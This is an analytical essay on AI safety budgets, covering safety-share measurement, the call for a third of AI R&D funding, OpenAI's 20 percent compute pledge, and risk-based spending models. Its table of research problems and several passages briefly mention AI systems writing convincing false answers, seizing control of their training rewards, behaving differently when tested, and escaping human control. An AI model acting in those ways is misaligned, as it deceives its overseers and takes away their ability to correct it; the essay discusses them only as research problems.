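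Outsiders can sometimes estimate headcounts from job titles and author lists, and headcounts are fairly informative about work that needs more thought than compute. But they count a researcher with a laptop the same as a researcher with 10,000 chips, and they depend on where a company draws the boundaries of its teams. If 1,000 people work in R&D, with 80 on safety teams, 40 in security and 100 training models to behave well, the safety share could be 8, 12 or 22 percent. Headcounts will also become less informative if AI agents do more of the research, because a count of staff leaves out agents like the nine in Anthropic's April experiment.

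Publications are the easiest thing to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke gave the titles to Google's model Gemini Flash 3, which estimated the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how each company's safety share had changed.

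The results surprised Finke, who had expected Anthropic to do best. The share of Anthropic's publications that were about safety had fallen steadily, while OpenAI's share had risen and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke suggested that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally. But Finke also recognised that Anthropic might be doing as much safety work as before, and that its share might have fallen because its product teams had started publishing more.

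The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If 40 percent of its work were about safety, a random sample of 17 posts would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points at the 90 percent confidence level that Finke used. With OpenAI's six posts a year, the margin would be about 33 points. Fitting a curve across several years reduces the uncertainty, but Finke acknowledges that the companies' ranges overlap or almost overlap.

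Rounding each title's probability to zero or one can add a further error. If ten titles each have a 40 percent chance of being about safety, the best estimate is that four are, but rounding gives zero. A title may also be a poor guide to a post's content, since a post announcing a new model can contain a long safety evaluation.

Which publications the study counts matters more than any of this. Readers who commented on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* identified several biases, which don't all point in the same direction. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site that the study hadn't included, so it understated Anthropic's safety share. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its chatbots, which lowers its safety share compared with companies that do less of that work.

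The most serious bias inflates safety's apparent share of research at every company. Developers often publish safety work but rarely publish research that would help competitors build more capable models. If a company publishes 8 of its 10 safety projects and 12 of its 90 capabilities projects, safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but 10 percent of its projects. One commenter concluded that nobody can answer Finke's question from public data, because the question is about the share of work on frontier language models, and companies publish little of that work.

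Finke also thinks the study's biggest fault is that it gives every publication the same weight. A short post about one test counts as much as a project that occupied 20 people for a year. The study can't measure the share of spending that goes to safety, but it is useful for showing what companies choose to publicise, and the decline at Anthropic is a fair reason to ask the company what happened.

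### How growth changes the share

Anthropic hopes that measurements like its 6 percent will show how priorities change, but a change in the share can be hard to interpret in a company that is growing quickly. The share falls whenever total spending grows faster than safety spending, even if safety spending is rising. If safety spending doubles while the total triples, as in the Larkfield example, a 6 percent share becomes 4 percent.

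If a company doubled its safety spending while its total spending tripled, it could truthfully announce the increase even though safety's share of the total had fallen by a third.

Whether safety spending needs to keep pace with the rest of a company's budget depends on the work. A method for detecting deception might apply to every model the company builds, so its cost needn't grow with the budget. But testing has to grow if the company releases more models, and monitoring has to grow if it runs more agents. A falling share is therefore more worrying for monitoring than for research on general methods, but a single percentage combines the two.

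Growth on this scale is realistic. Epoch AI reported that rising revenue and funding had let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world's total supply was growing, and expected this to continue in 2026. Revenue can also grow faster than a safety budget. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter, and considers that disappointing by the company's standards. If safety spending had equalled 5 percent of revenue in the second quarter and stayed the same in dollars, it would have fallen to about 3.4 percent of revenue in the third.

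A slowdown would move the share the other way. Dean and Larsen describe one in which capabilities R&D falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and much of the difference goes to customers. If safety research stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of R&D compute would rise from about 6 percent to 17 percent. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

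### Comparing the figures with other industries

The nuclear figure is the least comparable because it is a share of what a plant costs to build. The closest AI equivalent would be safety's share of the full cost of bringing a model to release, including experiments, training, testing and safeguards. Even then, a plant's cost is spread over decades of operation, while a developer may replace a model within a year.

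Drug development is a closer comparison because safety spending in both fields can be expressed as a share of R&D spending. The 8.8 percent in the worked example is below the 12 percent from a narrow count of drug safety spending, but other ways of treating the same drug costs give anywhere from 6 to 20 percent. For airliners, testing and certification alone take 2 to 9 percent of development costs, so 8.8 percent would be near the top of that range. On narrow counts, an AI developer might therefore not be far behind these industries, although the 8.8 percent depends on an invented budget and a narrow count for AI could be considerably lower.

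The critics' case is stronger on broad counts. If compute is 80 percent of R&D spending, a developer could count every employee as a safety worker and still need to classify 37.5 percent of its compute as safety work to reach 50 percent, the bottom of Schons's range for drugs. That is more than six times Anthropic's figure of 6 percent. A very broad definition could reach that share, but nobody has counted AI spending that way, and the result can't be inferred from Anthropic's compute figure.

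Outsiders therefore can't yet measure AI developers' share on the same basis as the industry figures. The claim that it is much lower is plausible for broad counts but unproven. The strong reading of the argument requires a comparable measurement, because a developer can't aim for an industry's share without knowing how to calculate its own in the same way. The weak reading doesn't require a comparison with other industries here. If Anthropic's share fell from 6 percent to 3 under an unchanged definition, or a competitor using the same definition reported 1 percent, that would be a better reason for concern than a gap between an AI developer's share and a nuclear plant's.

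## The call for at least one third of AI research budgets

The best-known figure for AI safety spending comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), not from another industry. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into "ensuring safety and ethical use". The paper had 24 authors, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They posted it in October, about a week before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio said the investment had to come quickly because "AI is progressing much faster than the precautions taken", according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say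 Top Researchers* (2023).

*Science* published a revised version in May 2024, with one more author and the same fraction. In both versions, one third is a minimum that applies to companies and to governments that fund research.

### What the money was for

The preprint listed five research problems. By the time the paper reached *Science*, Bengio and colleagues had expanded the list to nine:

| Research problem | What researchers would have to do |
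|---|---|
| Oversight and honesty | Catch models that exploit weak supervision, for example by writing false but convincing answers |
| Robustness | Make models behave predictably in new situations |
| Interpretability and transparency | Learn how models work inside, instead of testing them by trial and error |
| Inclusive AI development | Reduce bias and take account of the values of the many populations that AI affects |
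| Emerging challenges | Prepare for failures that have appeared only in theory or the laboratory, such as a model seizing control of its own training rewards |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Find out what a model can do, and predict it before training |
| Evaluating alignment | Find out whether a model would use dangerous capabilities, even if it behaves differently in tests |
| Risk assessment | Estimate the risk to society, which depends on much more than the model |
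| Resilience | Detect and defend against influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks that use AI |

Solving the first five would help developers build reliably safe systems. Progress on the other four would help governments regulate AI, or limit the damage when safety measures fail.

Nearly all of this is safety research, because no adequate method exists yet. If only such research counts towards the third, Larkfield, the invented company with an $8 billion R&D budget, can count only $200 million of its safety spending, which lowers its safety share of R&D from 7.5 percent to 2.5 percent. But Bengio and colleagues also want the money to go towards "ensuring AI safety and ethical use" in general, which could easily include running established tests and misuse filters.

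The list also covers more than catastrophes. A company could meet the call as written by spending a third of its R&D budget on reducing bias and nothing on loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments use prizes and advance market commitments as well as ordinary research grants. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. This could suit a problem like evaluating alignment, where a government can describe the tool it wants without knowing which research team is likely to produce it.

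### Where the third comes from

Bengio and colleagues don't derive the fraction. They introduce it with the words "Given the stakes", and readers have to look for the rest of their reasoning in the surrounding pages. They argue that AI could soon cause enormous harm, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They also argue that training bigger models isn't enough to solve the problems they list, though it is enough for many capabilities problems. Few people have worked on the listed problems, so more R&D may lead to progress.

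These are good reasons to spend more on safety, but none of them implies a particular number. Someone could accept them all and ask for a fifth of the budget, or half. Choosing a number requires a claim about how much additional spending would achieve, and the paper makes that claim cautiously. It says that some of the problems may need leaps of progress, and that it is uncertain whether technical work can solve them in time.

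"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" cites, as evidence of neglect, an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. The estimate covers the whole field, including university research on subjects such as medical imaging, so it doesn't show what frontier developers spend. It does support the claim that many safety problems had received little attention by 2024.

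In the paper, Bengio and colleagues cite pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as evidence that government oversight can reduce risk, and they take the idea of safety cases from aviation, medical devices and defence software. They don't use any industry's spending ratio, so the doubts about the nuclear and drug figures don't affect the call for a third, and neither would better figures.

The one-third sentence in *Science* cites only *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues. The citation seems to support the research problems, not the fraction. In the preprint, the one-third sentence has no citation, and the next sentence, about the importance of addressing those problems, cites the same paper.

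### Equal funding for safety and capabilities

Both versions describe a third of the R&D budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The two amounts are equal only if capabilities also get about a third, which leaves another third for something else. If Larkfield spent a third of its R&D budget ($2.67 billion) on safety and the remaining $5.33 billion on capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities. Equal funding would then require $4 billion for each, or half the budget.

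An even three-way split is more plausible for a public funder than for a frontier developer. A science agency might spend a third of its AI budget on making models more capable, a third on safety, and a third on using existing models to forecast floods or read X-rays. A frontier developer probably does much less of the third kind of R&D. In Dean and Larsen's invented breakdown, capabilities R&D uses 16 times as much compute as all other R&D.

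The paper may use "comparable" loosely, in which case half as much might qualify. The Logic reported that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, so the paper's minimum may be lower than at least two of its authors wanted.

The call also leaves open where the money should come from. Larkfield could reach a third by moving $2.07 billion to safety from its other R&D, which would shrink by 28 percent. Or it could keep its other R&D spending unchanged and raise another $3.1 billion for safety, which would then receive $3.7 billion of an $11.1 billion total. Only the transfer is likely to slow capabilities research.

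Summaries of the call have made it vaguer. According to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the publisher of *Science* described it as a call for at least a third of companies' and funders' "budgets", without the words "AI R&D". For Larkfield, that could mean a third of its combined spending on R&D and data centres, or about $9.3 billion, which is more than its whole R&D budget. Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper*, a summary from a Canadian research institute where several of the authors work, mentions only "a greater proportion", which Larkfield could satisfy by going from 7.5 percent to 7.6 percent.

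### Other figures from the same experts

A week after the preprint came out, 19 attendees of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held near Oxford, published a similar demand. In their statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". All four people who convened the meeting (Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) had also co-written the preprint, so the statement isn't independent support for the number.

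Zhang, a professor at Tsinghua University and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, soon gave a lower figure. At a forum in Beijing in March 2024, he said that AI developers should allocate 10 percent of their funds to studying risk, according to Yicai. Two months later, *Science* published the one-third paper, which he co-wrote. He may not have changed his mind, because a company's "funds" could include much more than its R&D budget, and studying risk is only part of ensuring safety. Ten percent of Larkfield's $12 billion revenue, for example, would equal 15 percent of its R&D budget.

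Hinton has asked for a share of companies' compute instead of their money. In June 2024, he wanted them to use 20 to 30 percent of it to study how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). By April 2025, he was asking for "like a third" of their compute for safety research, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. CBS asked the companies named in its report how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number.

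If Hinton meant R&D compute, his later figure is close to the original call. For example, if compute is 80 percent of a developer's R&D spending, and safety gets a third of the compute and a fifth of the staff budget, safety gets about 31 percent of R&D spending. But if he meant all compute, including the compute used to serve customers, he was asking for considerably more, because a third of all compute is about half of R&D compute in Dean and Larsen's breakdown.

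| Source of the figure | Date | Share | Of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge | July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date, over four years | Aligning AI much smarter than people |
| Preprint and *Science* paper | October 2023, May 2024 | At least one third | AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use |
| Statement from the Oxford meeting | October 2023 | At least one third | AI R&D | Safety |
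| Zhang | March 2024 | 10% | "Funds" | Studying risk |
| Hinton | June 2024 | 20–30% | Computing resources | How AI might escape human control |
| Hinton | April 2025 | About one third | Computing power | Safety research |

No signatory appears to have withdrawn or revised the one-third figure in 2025 or 2026, and Hinton's remark to CBS seems to be its most recent restatement. He and Bengio have recently campaigned for other measures. In October 2026, they joined more than 400 colleagues in an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that they also want companies to deny internet access by default to models capable of hacking.

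That month, Bengio also urged safety-minded researchers to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His advice is compatible with the call for one third, since public funders could pay for the researchers' work elsewhere. But a company that lost many of these researchers would find it harder to spend a third of its research budget effectively on safety.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

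Before the preprint appeared, OpenAI had announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it would dedicate 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and expected many other teams to contribute.

OpenAI's pledge covers 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though people often shorten this to 20 percent of its compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute then and tripled that every year. If the pledge meant 20 units in each of its four years, safety's share would start at 20 percent and fall below 1 percent in the fourth year, when the company had 2,700 units. If it meant 20 units in total, or 5 a year, the share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

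OpenAI's own researchers apparently didn't know which meaning was right. A source cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the company never gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. The source thought the promise could even have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The team got much less compute than it expected on any of the more generous readings. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that its compute never came close to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike's statement makes their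 account more credible.

Five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage it was actually using. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), refers to 20 percent of the company's "computing resources" and omits the July 2023 cut-off. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company".

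Altman had some basis for this, since the original announcement mentioned other teams. But in that announcement, OpenAI reserved the compute for aligning much smarter AI and described its work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as separate. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could keep the promise partly with compute it was going to use anyway.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded, even if the Superalignment team never got its share. Outsiders couldn't confirm it, because OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or how much of that has gone to safety.

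### The case for a round number

One third could still be a useful demand even though nobody calculated it. Journalists and politicians can remember it, and companies would find it much harder to satisfy with a token increase than a request for "a greater proportion". A company at 6 percent clearly falls short, by the definition used to calculate that figure, and people can say so without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

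A common number could also help competitors act together. If a developer with a $10 billion R&D budget raised its safety share from 6 percent to a third by itself, it would have $6.7 billion left for everything else, while a rival of the same size that stayed at 6 percent would have $9.4 billion. If both made the change, neither would fall behind. Hinton doubted that companies would choose safety over profits on their own, but he told BNN Bloomberg that they might not object "if all of them had to do it", since it would be equally difficult for everyone.

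Requiring a fraction of the budget treats companies of different sizes more evenly than requiring a fixed amount. Suppose one developer has $10 billion for R&D, another has $2 billion, and neither spends anything on safety. If both have to spend a third, the larger one keeps its five-to-one advantage in the rest of its budget. If both have to spend $1 billion, the larger one gives up a tenth of its budget and the smaller one gives up half. The burden of a required fraction still wouldn't be exactly equal, because a developer already spending 15 percent on safety has less money to move than one spending 3 percent.

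The coordination argument explains why a group of experts would settle on one figure and repeat it, but not why that figure should be a third, since a fifth or a half would work equally well if everyone used it. The argument also depends on including foreign competitors. Hinton thinks governments will eventually coordinate because no country wants a superintelligence to take over, but a company deciding its budget this year can't rely on that.

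### Objections and replies

The one-third figure is open to the complaint that it is arbitrary, and comparing it to a speed limit only partly answers that. Many useful limits are partly arbitrary. A limit of 30 miles an hour is a round number, and nobody thinks driving suddenly becomes dangerous at 31, so rounding is defensible. But traffic engineers can compare accidents on roads with different limits, while nobody can compare AI developers that have spent a third with similar ones that have spent a tenth. The experts' own numbers also vary too widely to be explained by rounding, from Zhang's 10 percent to the 50 percent that equal funding could require. Across that range, Larkfield would have to provide between $800 million and $4 billion from its R&D budget.

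A defender might also argue that if the right share is unknown, it is better to spend too much than too little. Bengio and colleagues take this view of preparation in general. The argument would justify erring upwards from a reasonable estimate, but it doesn't provide a way to make that estimate, and without one it would equally support a half or three-quarters. Spending too much also has drawbacks, since money that produces little safety could have sped up useful products, and a careful developer that wastes it may lose ground to a reckless one.

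The lack of a definition is a more serious problem. The nine research problems help by excluding much ordinary product work, but they leave unclear how to count work that also has a commercial purpose. Robustness, for example, is on the list, but customers also pay for it. If Larkfield had $2.07 billion of robustness work that it currently counts as capabilities R&D, it could reach a third by relabeling all of that work, without changing anything its researchers do.

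Bengio and colleagues provide the beginnings of a rule against this. They want the money to go to problems that bigger models won't solve, and they note that some aspects of robustness improve as models grow while others don't or even get worse. Under such a rule, Larkfield could count only work on the aspects that don't improve with scale. But someone would have to predict which ones those are, and the company would probably know more about that than its auditors.

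OpenAI's experience suggests that these problems arise in practice. Its pledge had a number, a deadline and a fairly specific purpose, which is more than the one-third call has, but people still disagreed about the total, the schedule and the work that counted. A round number is easy to check only once all three are settled. A company that had announced a share of current R&D compute each quarter, under a published definition, would have found it much harder to reinterpret its pledge.

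Even a third spent honestly wouldn't necessarily make a model safe, and a company might use the figure to suggest that it had done enough. Bengio and colleagues clearly don't intend that. They want the money to get the necessary research done, but they also want developers to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and governments to be ready to halt development if necessary. When the Oxford statement came out, Russell said that developers who can't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

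### How much authority the experts give the number

Many of those calling for the one-third share have spent decades building machine-learning systems, so their agreement deserves weight on questions such as whether researchers can reliably oversee or interpret advanced models. Some also have past or present ties to AI companies, so they may have something to lose. Bengio and colleagues disclose that Jeff Clune advises Google DeepMind, that Anca Dragan took a post there after they had written the manuscript, and that Gillian Hadfield used to advise OpenAI. Others work at universities and institutes that could benefit from more public money for safety research, which is a reason for some caution.

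The authors are also a selected group, since people who thought the risks were exaggerated had little reason to join. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, isn't an author and has often dismissed the fear that AI will take over.

The agreement of 25 experts is weaker evidence for the one-third figure than it seems from the list of names. They signed a short consensus paper with many recommendations, and someone who privately preferred 20 or 50 percent could reasonably have done so. If they had separately estimated the right share and most had arrived at about a third, that would be worth taking seriously even without a published calculation. Two of them gave their own numbers in 2024, and both were below a third, although they were shares of different totals.

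Deciding how much to spend also takes knowledge that machine learning expertise doesn't automatically provide, such as how quickly a field can absorb money and how much risk each extra dollar removes. Even the size of the risk is very uncertain. Hinton puts the chance of AI taking control at 10 to 20 percent but called this a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

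The experts' agreement therefore supports the view that safety research is badly underfunded and that a small increase wouldn't be enough, but it gives very little reason to prefer a third to a fifth or a half. Even if the fraction is arbitrary, a developer that spends 6 percent of its AI research budget on safety would still have to answer the experts' reasons for wanting much more, while one that spends 25 percent could fairly ask what the extra spending would achieve.

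## Calculating a share from the risk instead of from another industry

Anyone with estimates of how dangerous AI is and how much safety a dollar buys could work out a safety budget without looking at other industries. Neither the nuclear range nor the call for a third is based on such estimates. A few people have tried to calculate a budget this way, with methods that range from a few lines of arithmetic in a forum post to economists' models.

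### Waiting until AI could cause another Chernobyl

ptd takes 25 percent from nuclear plants, but uses the danger of AI to decide when companies should reach that share. The proposed trigger is a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

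ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion. For AI, ptd uses the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, "arguably" the most damaging AI attack so far, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd then assumes that AI becomes twice as dangerous with every 5 points. Using $4.5 billion, the middle of the range for Binance, the calculation is:

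700 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 156, or about 7.3 doublings

7.3 × 5 ≈ 36 points

169 + 36 = 205

The arithmetic is right, and the trigger changes little with the exact size of the theft. A loss of $3 billion would put it at 208, and a loss of $6 billion would put it at 203. The best public score has risen by about 15 points in the eleven months since Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. At that pace, a public model would reach 205 around the end of 2028.

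ptd admits that the assumptions are much weaker than the arithmetic. The 5 points come from a comparison with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI says only that 5 points seemed to match a doubling of the time horizon when it launched the index. The two measures haven't moved together since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth accelerated that year by 90 percent for the best ECI score and by 40 percent for the time horizon. If both figures are right, the number of points per doubling rose by about 36 percent. Raising ptd's 5 points by that much gives 6.8, which moves the trigger from 205 to 218. ptd cites a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts at a score of 210, which is below the new trigger.

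The gain in ability behind each doubling of the time horizon also varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Task length and difficulty are more regularly related above 30 minutes, so the problem probably affects the older data behind the 5 points more than forecasts for current models.

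Only ptd's assumption connects the time horizon to damage. A model that can work alone for twice as long might do ten times the damage, or no more than before if its targets have better defences. The starting point is also doubtful, because a theft moves money to the thieves, whereas Chernobyl destroyed homes, farmland and a power station.

A company might not know when it had reached the trigger. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro is nearly 7 points wide, which is more than the increase that ptd treats as doubling the danger. Epoch AI also refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change after its release, and Epoch AI may revise the scale itself. Kinniment and colleagues at METR warn that the AI research abilities of public models are getting harder to measure, and a company may be using a stronger model internally.

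Even a perfect measure of possible damage would leave out its probability. If a $700 billion accident has a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss is $7 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $7 billion. The worst case is the same, but the second risk justifies far more spending. How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves. Under ptd's assumptions, companies that raised their safety share in proportion to the danger would spend 0.16 percent of compute at a score of 169, 25 percent at 205, 50 percent at 210 and all of it at 215.

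### When the next dollar stops being worth it

Economists would usually set a safety budget by comparing its cost with the harm it prevents. Let *s* be safety spending, *L* the loss from a disaster, and *p(s)* the chance of the disaster after spending *s*. The best budget makes the total of these two costs as small as possible:

total cost = *s* + *p(s)* × *L*

If each additional dollar spent on safety reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, the company should keep spending until the next dollar would reduce it by only one dollar. This reduction is called the marginal return.

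To get a number, we need to know how the risk responds to spending. A simple assumption is that each additional amount *k* cuts the chance of disaster to about 37 percent of what it was:

*p(s)* = *p*₀ × e^(−*s*/*k*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of disaster with no safety spending, and a larger *k* means a harder problem. Setting the marginal return equal to one dollar gives the best budget:

best *s* = *k* × ln(*p*₀*L* ÷ *k*)

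If the result is negative, the best budget is zero. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected loss *p*₀*L* is $10 billion.

| *k* | Best safety budget | Chance of disaster afterwards | Expected loss afterwards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $3 billion | $3.6 billion | 0.3% | $3 billion | $6.6 billion |
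| $6 billion | $3.1 billion | 0.6% | $6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| $10 billion | Zero | 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion |

As the problem gets harder, the best budget first rises and then falls. When *k* is small, a modest budget removes most of the risk. When *k* is somewhat larger, the company has to spend more to get a good result. The best budget peaks at about $3.7 billion, which is 37 percent of the expected loss. Beyond that point, each dollar reduces the risk so little that spending less is better, and when *k* reaches $10 billion, even the first dollar only breaks even. The earlier reply that unsolved problems call for more spending is therefore right only up to the peak.

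A greater danger always justifies at least as much spending as a smaller one, but the spending doesn't rise in proportion. With *k* at $3 billion, doubling the expected loss from $10 billion to $20 billion raises the best budget from $3.6 billion to $5.7 billion. Doubling the loss again, to $40 billion, adds another $2.1 billion to the budget.

The formula gives a dollar amount, so the share depends on how much the company spends on R&D. A safety budget of $3.6 billion is 45 percent of R&D for Larkfield, which spends $8 billion, but only 7 percent for a developer that spends $50 billion. The larger developer may well create more risk, but if *k* stayed at $3 billion, its expected loss would have to be more than 500 times Larkfield's for 45 percent to be the right share.

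The best budget for society can also differ greatly from the best budget for the company. Suppose Larkfield would go bankrupt after a disaster and pay only 5 percent of the damage. Its own expected loss is then $500 million instead of $10 billion. If *k* is $1 billion, the best budget for society is $2.3 billion, but Larkfield would spend nothing if it considered only its own costs.

Research doesn't always produce the smooth improvement that the formula assumes. A programme might achieve nothing until it has spent $5 billion, then remove 80 percent of the risk and prevent an expected loss of $8 billion. That programme is worth funding, but a company that checked only whether the next dollar paid off would never start it. The rule is therefore more useful for established work, such as testing and filtering, than for research like Fenwick's search for a new training method.

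### Delay as an alternative to spending

The risk can be unacceptable even when the best safety budget is zero. In the last row of the table, the expected loss is still $10 billion, and a developer that can't reduce it with safety spending may be able to reduce it in another way. Suppose postponing the system for a year costs $4 billion in lost benefits but halves the chance of disaster, perhaps because other organisations have time to strengthen their defences. The delay prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, so it is worthwhile even though safety spending isn't. If researchers also found a better method during that year, and *k* fell to $3 billion, $1.5 billion of safety spending would become worthwhile.

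Several proposals for AI companies rely more on restraint than on safety budgets. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. One option from the AI Futures Project, with example figures, gives at least 70 percent of a company's compute to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research. The safety share happens to match ptd's, but much of the effect would come from limiting everything else to 5 percent.

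People disagree about whether delay would work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in late November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, since America's lead over China is far too short for it to slow down alone for that long. In terms of the formula, Lifland thinks *k* is very large now and will fall only with time. Amodei's point about rivals concerns how much a delay would reduce *p*, because the chance of disaster might not fall if someone else built the same system.

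### Jones's model of what society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), through reduced economic activity, to address Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. In a survey he cites, experts' median estimate of the risk from AI was 5 percent. He suggests that if the response to Covid was reasonable, a response to AI of at least that size could be too.

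The comparison has the same weakness as the industry shares, since the fact that a country spent 4 percent doesn't show that 4 percent was right. Jones considers a second calculation more informative. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, known as the value of a statistical life. At that rate, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP.

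This is what people should be willing to pay to remove the risk completely, so Jones built a model that also asks how much of it spending would remove. He divides the risk into a part that no amount of money can eliminate and a part that shrinks as spending grows, in the same way as in the formula above. His central assumptions are:

- The risk of extinction without any safety spending is 1 percent.
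- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP removes half of what can be eliminated, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.
- The danger arrives in ten years.

A shortcut in his slides gives 40 percent of GDP as the best level of spending under these assumptions. The shortcut leaves out how quickly the returns diminish, and solving the same equation exactly gives about 16 percent. The exact answer falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, and to zero if it is 0.2 percent.

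Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. In the main set, the initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could eliminate from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also tried giving some weight to a future generation and widening the range of risk.

| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of GDP | Simulations where the best spending is zero | Simulations where it is at least 1% of GDP |
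|---|---|---|---|
| People value only their own lives, risk 0–2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Same risk, some concern for the next generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| People value only their own lives, risk 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Results vary widely around the average. In a third of the main simulations, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is tiny or because spending does little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford, puts that at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

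### Objections to the value of a life

The $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks. If people will pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, economists multiply $100 by 100,000 to get $10 million. A 1 percent chance of death is a thousand times larger, so the same calculation implies that people would pay $100,000 to avoid it, but someone who would pay $100 may not have $100,000. Jones's full model partly accounts for this, because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less, but the simple calculation does not.

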